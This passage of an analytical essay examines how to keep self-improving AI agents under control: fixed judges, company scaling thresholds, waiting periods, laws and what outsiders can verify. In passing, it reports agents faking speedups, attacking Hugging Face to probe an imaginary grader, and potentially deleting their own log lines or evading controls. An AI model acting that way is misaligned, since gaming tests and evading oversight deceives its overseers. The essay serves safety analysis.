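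Even with a fixed score, the goal of scoring higher has no stopping point. These experiments ended because people had limited them to 80 rounds, 100 rounds or two cycles. The agent therefore has to be unable to change its total budget as well as its score.

Designers sometimes fix these parts for reasons other than safety. To save computing power, Zhang and colleagues kept their agents from changing how parents are chosen, but they suggest letting later versions do so. They also suggest building an unmodifiable component that can evaluate and halt everything else, which is much closer to Huxiu's rule.

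### Cheating and luck

Even a judge that no agent can alter may reward the wrong thing. The initial agent in AIDE² produced many false speedups on the GPU tasks. According to Huxiu, the hidden tests reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Hidden tests also protect against luck, which can look like improvement when a loop tries many versions. Suppose 80 versions of an agent can each solve half of a large set of problems, and each is tested on 60 problems from that set. The luckiest will score about 66%, and a loop that picks the top scorer will record a false gain of 16 points. On a fresh test, the same version would probably score about 50% again. Luck can also inflate a private score if the loop uses it to pick the survivors, so Weco's results on the three unseen benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than the scores inside the loop.

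Hiding a judge doesn't make it inaccessible, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn about a grader that they couldn't see and that didn't exist. It is safer to run the judge on a machine the agent can't access and have the judge collect its own evidence. In the experiment with the markers, a program outside the agent could have recorded each tool call as it happened, so deleting lines from the agent's log would have achieved nothing.

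### Work without a clear score

The University of Cambridge paper *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, improvement slows or stops. For example, a test of 60 problems can't rank two agents that both solve all 60. In *Who evaluates the evaluator*, the University of Cambridge team (2026) argues that any self-improving system needs evaluators that improve automatically along with it. The team's system develops the evaluators and the agents together.

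This is a serious objection to a fixed judge, and it applies most strongly to research, where nobody can write the final test in advance. The Cambridge design also includes a step that anchors the evaluators. The agents must not be able to change whatever serves as the anchor, so the principle still holds one level up. A company could instead let people replace the judge between runs, which would keep people in control of the standard, but the loop would have to wait for them.

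The loop may not work if the judge is too weak. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that it could stop after the first round if the AI can't tell whether what it has developed is any good. MASS offers some evidence against this, since its loop improved even though its judge at first disagreed with the outside judges more than a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues found that replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than also replacing the part that proposes new workflows. In their experiment, proposing better workflows seems to have been harder than recognising them.

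The outside judges in MASS would have revealed a drift in the model's standards, but they couldn't have prevented it, because nothing in the loop depended on their judgments. They could serve as a safeguard if the researchers discarded any new generation that the judges didn't prefer to the previous one. The loop would then be optimising partly for the judges' preferences, so the researchers would need different judges for the final assessment.

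Jiang (2026) told an engineering conference that automating the search had moved people "up the stack, not out of it", to work such as designing good evaluations. This fits the division between means and standards. It also makes mistakes in the evaluation the most damaging ones people can make, because a loop can exploit a flaw for 100 rounds before anyone looks.

### Better notes, tools and helpers

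A company that wanted to prevent its agents from improving would have to do more than lock their weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model never changed, but the agents went from solving a fifth of the problems to solving half.

An agent can also improve itself without a special improvement loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a software problem. *MetaSkill-Evolve* describes agents that rewrite their own skill files, written instructions for a type of task, after looking at records of earlier work. It proposes that agents improve the procedure for rewriting these files too. In another system, ACE, a model keeps a manual of lessons from its successes and failures. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports a gain of 10.6% on agent tasks from this manual alone.

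An agent that can't change itself could also improve its results by delegating the design of its workflows to a more capable agent. Lee and colleagues gave the original model workflows that the improved model had written. With its weights unchanged, the original model did better with these than with its own workflows in 64% of comparisons.

Banning agents from taking notes and writing small tools would make them much less useful, since both are part of doing a long job well. Designers can instead delete an agent's notes and tools when its task ends, so that it can improve during the task but can't accumulate ability over many tasks. Alternatively, people could review the notes before the next agent receives them, though this would mean more work for the reviewers.

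### The same skill

Zhang and colleagues designed their system around the fact that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's programs should also get better at rewriting its own. This overlap helps their system, but it makes the second separation hard to achieve through training, because rewriting its own code is not a separate skill that training could leave out.

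The same overlap appears in OpenAI's index of how well a model can contribute to AI R&D. According to Huxiu, the index includes debugging research systems, optimising programs for graphics processors and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Much of the work it covers is programming, so a company that trains a model to program better for ordinary customers should expect it to improve at AI R&D too.

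Anthropic has tried to separate AI development work from other coding in a product. Willison quotes its announcement that Claude Fable 5 would have safeguards, invisible to the user, to make it less effective at some AI development work, for instance by modifying the prompt. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and not to affect the vast majority of coding. Willison objects to a model that gives worse answers to questions about designing chips for machine learning without telling the user.

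Such safeguards also depend on recognising requests for capability improvement. One of the changes that improved the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a file editor that could replace one passage at a time. A request for such an editor looks like ordinary programming, so it is harder to recognise than a request for a new training method.

Restricting an agent's access is more reliable than restricting its skill. An agent without permission to change its own scaffold can't do so, however well it programs. But the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a simple program with two tools, and a capable agent could write something similar from scratch. The new program would still need a model to run on, so access to models and processors may be easier to control than the ability to write agent code.

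### Improving oneself and improving a successor

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent stays in the archive unchanged and the child is a new agent, so the population improves without any single agent changing. In AIDE², one agent rewrites another. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened that training by about 1%, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. Only later Gemini models could benefit. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) comes closer to the literal meaning of "self", because a model edits the weights it runs on, but the paper's experiments also include repairs to a damaged copy.

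The usual argument that agents have an incentive to improve themselves assumes that the improver benefits. An agent whose only goal is to finish a program by Friday gains nothing from a better successor next month. An agent with a lasting goal does gain, but only if the successor pursues the same goal, and ensuring this may be as hard for the agent as it was for its makers. It would therefore have reason to shape the successor's goals as well as its abilities. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this difficulty by requiring a proof that a rewrite serves its goal, but nobody can provide such a proof for a newly trained language model.

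People also have more control over a successor, because it begins as a separate system that they can test and reject while the old one keeps working. They cannot do this with an agent that revises its tools during a task, unless its designers make it wait for approval before each change.

An engineer can go further and never let an improved agent become the next improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides an estimate of how much improvement would be lost. Its best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% when improved agents took over writing the changes, but only to 39.0% when the original agent wrote them all. The fixed improver therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the gain, though its progress tapered off early. In Weco's test, the improved agent was faster as the improver but reached no higher score, so a fixed improver would only have taken longer.

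These comparisons come from small experiments, and the advantage of using an improved agent to make further improvements may grow as models become more capable. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that systems have become better at producing further improvements only in limited settings, and that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. For now, a developer can get most of the benefit from an agent that improves other agents but never itself. A rule against self-improvement would also have to cover successors and copies, because a ban only on agents rewriting their own running code would permit nearly everything these systems do.

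## Rules meant to hold the two apart

An early proposal for a rule on self-improvement also covered successors and copies. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a statement on "red lines" for AI. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

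### Direct prohibitions

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban would also cover creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company couldn't get around it by having one model build the next.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine approved their experiment and supplied the benchmarks, then let 80 rounds of changes go ahead without their involvement. The rule permits almost everything AI companies do now if approving the experiment is enough, but it forbids most automated research if people have to approve each change. Clicking to approve shouldn't be enough, since users of Claude Code approve nearly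 every permission request.

A person can also approve too much. If a manager explicitly tells an agent to keep improving the company's models, with no deadline or spending limit, and engineers help it, the company has met both conditions. But it has also combined an open-ended goal with AI R&D, which the two separations rule out. Another red line forbids actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence. That is closer to a rule about goals, though someone would have to define "unduly".

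*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the statement. But the signatories were scientists, who could not authorize anyone to inspect laboratories for breaches.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues instead that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until people can guarantee that those systems are secure. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He calls the permitted alternative Tool AI. For example, a self-driving car may be autonomous as long as it can only drive, and a general adviser may be very intelligent as long as it doesn't act on its own.

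This rule is stricter than either separation. It would forbid a highly capable general agent that looks after a payment service, even if the agent could never access a training system. It would also forbid the same agent from spending a week on a bounded research task. AlphaEvolve's search for faster algorithms would probably remain legal because it is so narrow. Inspectors wouldn't have to determine who chose the goal, but they would still have to decide how much autonomy is "high". Many of today's coding agents arguably have all three properties already, so governments would have to withdraw products that millions of people use.

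### Company thresholds

AI companies have written rules for when AI takes over much of their research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026, has the most detailed ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) have similar categories.

| Company | Threshold for ability | Threshold for speed |
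|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent surpasses human research scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
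| Google DeepMind | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one, which is stricter than it sounds. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two years' gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. To reach that in one year while compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. Anthropic also requires the new rate to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and further acceleration to look likely.

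None of these thresholds depends on who chooses the goals. A company could cross all of them while people picked every research problem, because agents could double the rate of progress just by carrying out assigned work fast enough. A company could also let a mediocre agent set its whole research agenda without crossing any of them.

Anthropic comes closest to a rule about goals in its recommendations for the industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that nobody has trained its models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. A model with no dangerous goals could also still choose the research problems.

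### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the AI R&D threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. So if Anthropic decides that it hasn't crossed the threshold, no outside review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't request one for the August 2026 report.

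Anthropic invited METR to review its reports. In February 2026, the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

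By August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

METR published this on November 5, almost four months after the date it concerned. If progress was about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, the delay saw as much progress as more than seven months would have at the old pace. A better process could shorten the delay, but the uncertainty will be harder to remove because the threshold of 2 falls well inside METR's confidence interval for the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,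 warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy still commits Anthropic to delays if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but a company in a close race will rarely have that evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework was stricter as written, since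 reaching "Critical" would halt development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz suspects that laboratories would change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless. Anthropic's April clarification of its threshold is weak evidence for this, because readers had complained that the old wording was unclear. METR's finding is better evidence. METR, an outside reviewer, thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, but both agreed that the immediate risk was low, and work on more capable models continued.

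### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI's latest safeguards mostly limit what a model can reach. After the pause that ended on October 1, the company set out separate measures for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes safety measures for AI in development in three stages") describes the most concrete ones. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

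The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to deceive an imaginary grader, so the time before anyone orders a stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds after. The automatic stop is useful because it doesn't wait for that order. It also gives the rule a clear test for a breach, because people can check whether a network connection exists but can't tell an agent's purpose by inspecting the connection.

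These measures partly support the second separation, since an agent that can't leave its sandbox can't rent processors or copy itself elsewhere. They don't prevent OpenAI's staff from using the finished model to build its successor or letting it choose the experiments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough, and aviation regulators expect similar ones. It would be a natural place to record who set an agent's objective and what makes the agent stop. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour, and the company says it is working towards full safety cases.

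On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is another limit on ability, though its stated purpose is to keep people in charge of the future.

### A waiting period

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September and followed it with a more specific plan in November.

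*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the most advanced models. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are too great to give up.

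Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't apply it to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the commitment quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

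This is the second separation with a time limit, and it applies to every new frontier model, whatever its goals. How much it slows a company depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which can keep working during the wait. If the new model makes research r times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/r)

days of work at the new speed.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
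|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2.3 days lost | 10 | 15 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

Waiting therefore sacrifices little when models improve gradually and a lot when one model is a huge leap, which is when people most need time to test it. But 14 days is very short for testing. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within the longer wait that Amodei proposes for the law but not the one Anthropic has adopted.

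Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers Amodei's offer hardly worth commenting on. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

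Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge is somewhat plausible for compulsory assessments and audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because a company in the lead has to hold back its best model while its rivals catch up.

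Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is just as suspicious of Amodei's September essay but wants the government to do more. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies pay them well, they depend on the companies, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

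Amodei's November plan answers part of this by proposing a law that would require the evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its recent work, apart from free use of the models. But METR still depends on the company's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact anything, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, evaluators need to know in advance that the company can't suppress a finding of a serious breach.

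### Laws on models used inside companies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These duties centre on models that a company puts on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then, and its preamble also exempts some purely internal uses. A company that kept a research model to itself could therefore argue that much of the Act didn't apply.

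A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, tells companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Its list of possible sources of that risk includes a model resisting changes to its goals and a model autonomously creating or improving AI models. These are close to goal selection and capability improvement, but the code doesn't forbid combining the two in one system.

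California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, and report certain incidents within 15 days. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

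New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

A company breaks the California law if it fails to publish its framework, departs from it or hides an incident. A company whose framework said that its agents would choose all its research problems, and described how it would manage the resulting risks, could follow that framework and stay within the law. These laws do make it riskier to lie about what happens inside a laboratory, and a stricter rule would also need to deter such lies.

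### What an outsider could verify

Outsiders can see an AI company's released models, its publications and perhaps the size of its data centres, but they can't tell from these which model wrote a piece of training code, let alone who thought of the experiment. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let elected officials read what the public can't.

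An embedded evaluator can see much more but still has to recognise a breach. Suppose Anthropic has just trained a new model, and during the 14-day wait an engineer asks the model to speed up a data-loading program. This is ordinary coding if the program serves customers and capability research if it feeds a training run. Often the same program will do both, and the engineer may not yet know where the code will be used.

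Besides the problem of definition, automatic checks could flag more requests than a small team could review. Staff might send the new model 100,000 requests during the wait, with 2% of them breaking the rule. A classifier that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of other requests would flag 1,800 breaches and 4,900 permitted requests, and would miss 200 breaches. Checking the flagged requests at five minutes each would take about 560 hours. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic, equal to two and a half full-time people, works about 200 hours in two weeks.

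A rule about access would be much easier to verify. The company could bar the new model from its training code, its research cluster and the production of training data, and an evaluator could check a list of permissions and the logs of a few systems. The rule would block some harmless work, including safety research that involves training models. It also wouldn't stop an engineer from asking the new model for advice in a separate window and typing in the answer by hand. But a company couldn't hand large amounts of research to the model that way without slowing down considerably, so the rule would prevent most of what it was meant to prevent.

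An evaluator can trust the logs only as far as the people who keep them. An "eyes on everything" system like Anthropic's would record most of what an evaluator needs, provided the evaluator can read the originals and the company's own agents can't edit them. Employees are another check, because an engineer who works with the new model every day is more likely than an outside evaluator to know that a "customer" project is really a training project. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous complaints, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

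Limits on a single agent's goal are also fairly easy to inspect. An evaluator can ask to see each research agent's written objective, deadline and budget, and test whether the scaffold shuts the agent down when the budget runs out. To catch an open-ended goal made of many short tasks, the evaluator would have to check how often the company renews the same agent's work.

Showing that a person chose the problem is much harder. A signature shows only that somebody approved it, and the list of options may have come from a model. The evaluator could compare what the models proposed with what the company did. If researchers rejected a third of the proposals and could explain why, they were probably still making the choice. If they accepted 97 out of 100, either the proposals were excellent or nobody was choosing any more, and the evaluator couldn't tell which from the records alone.
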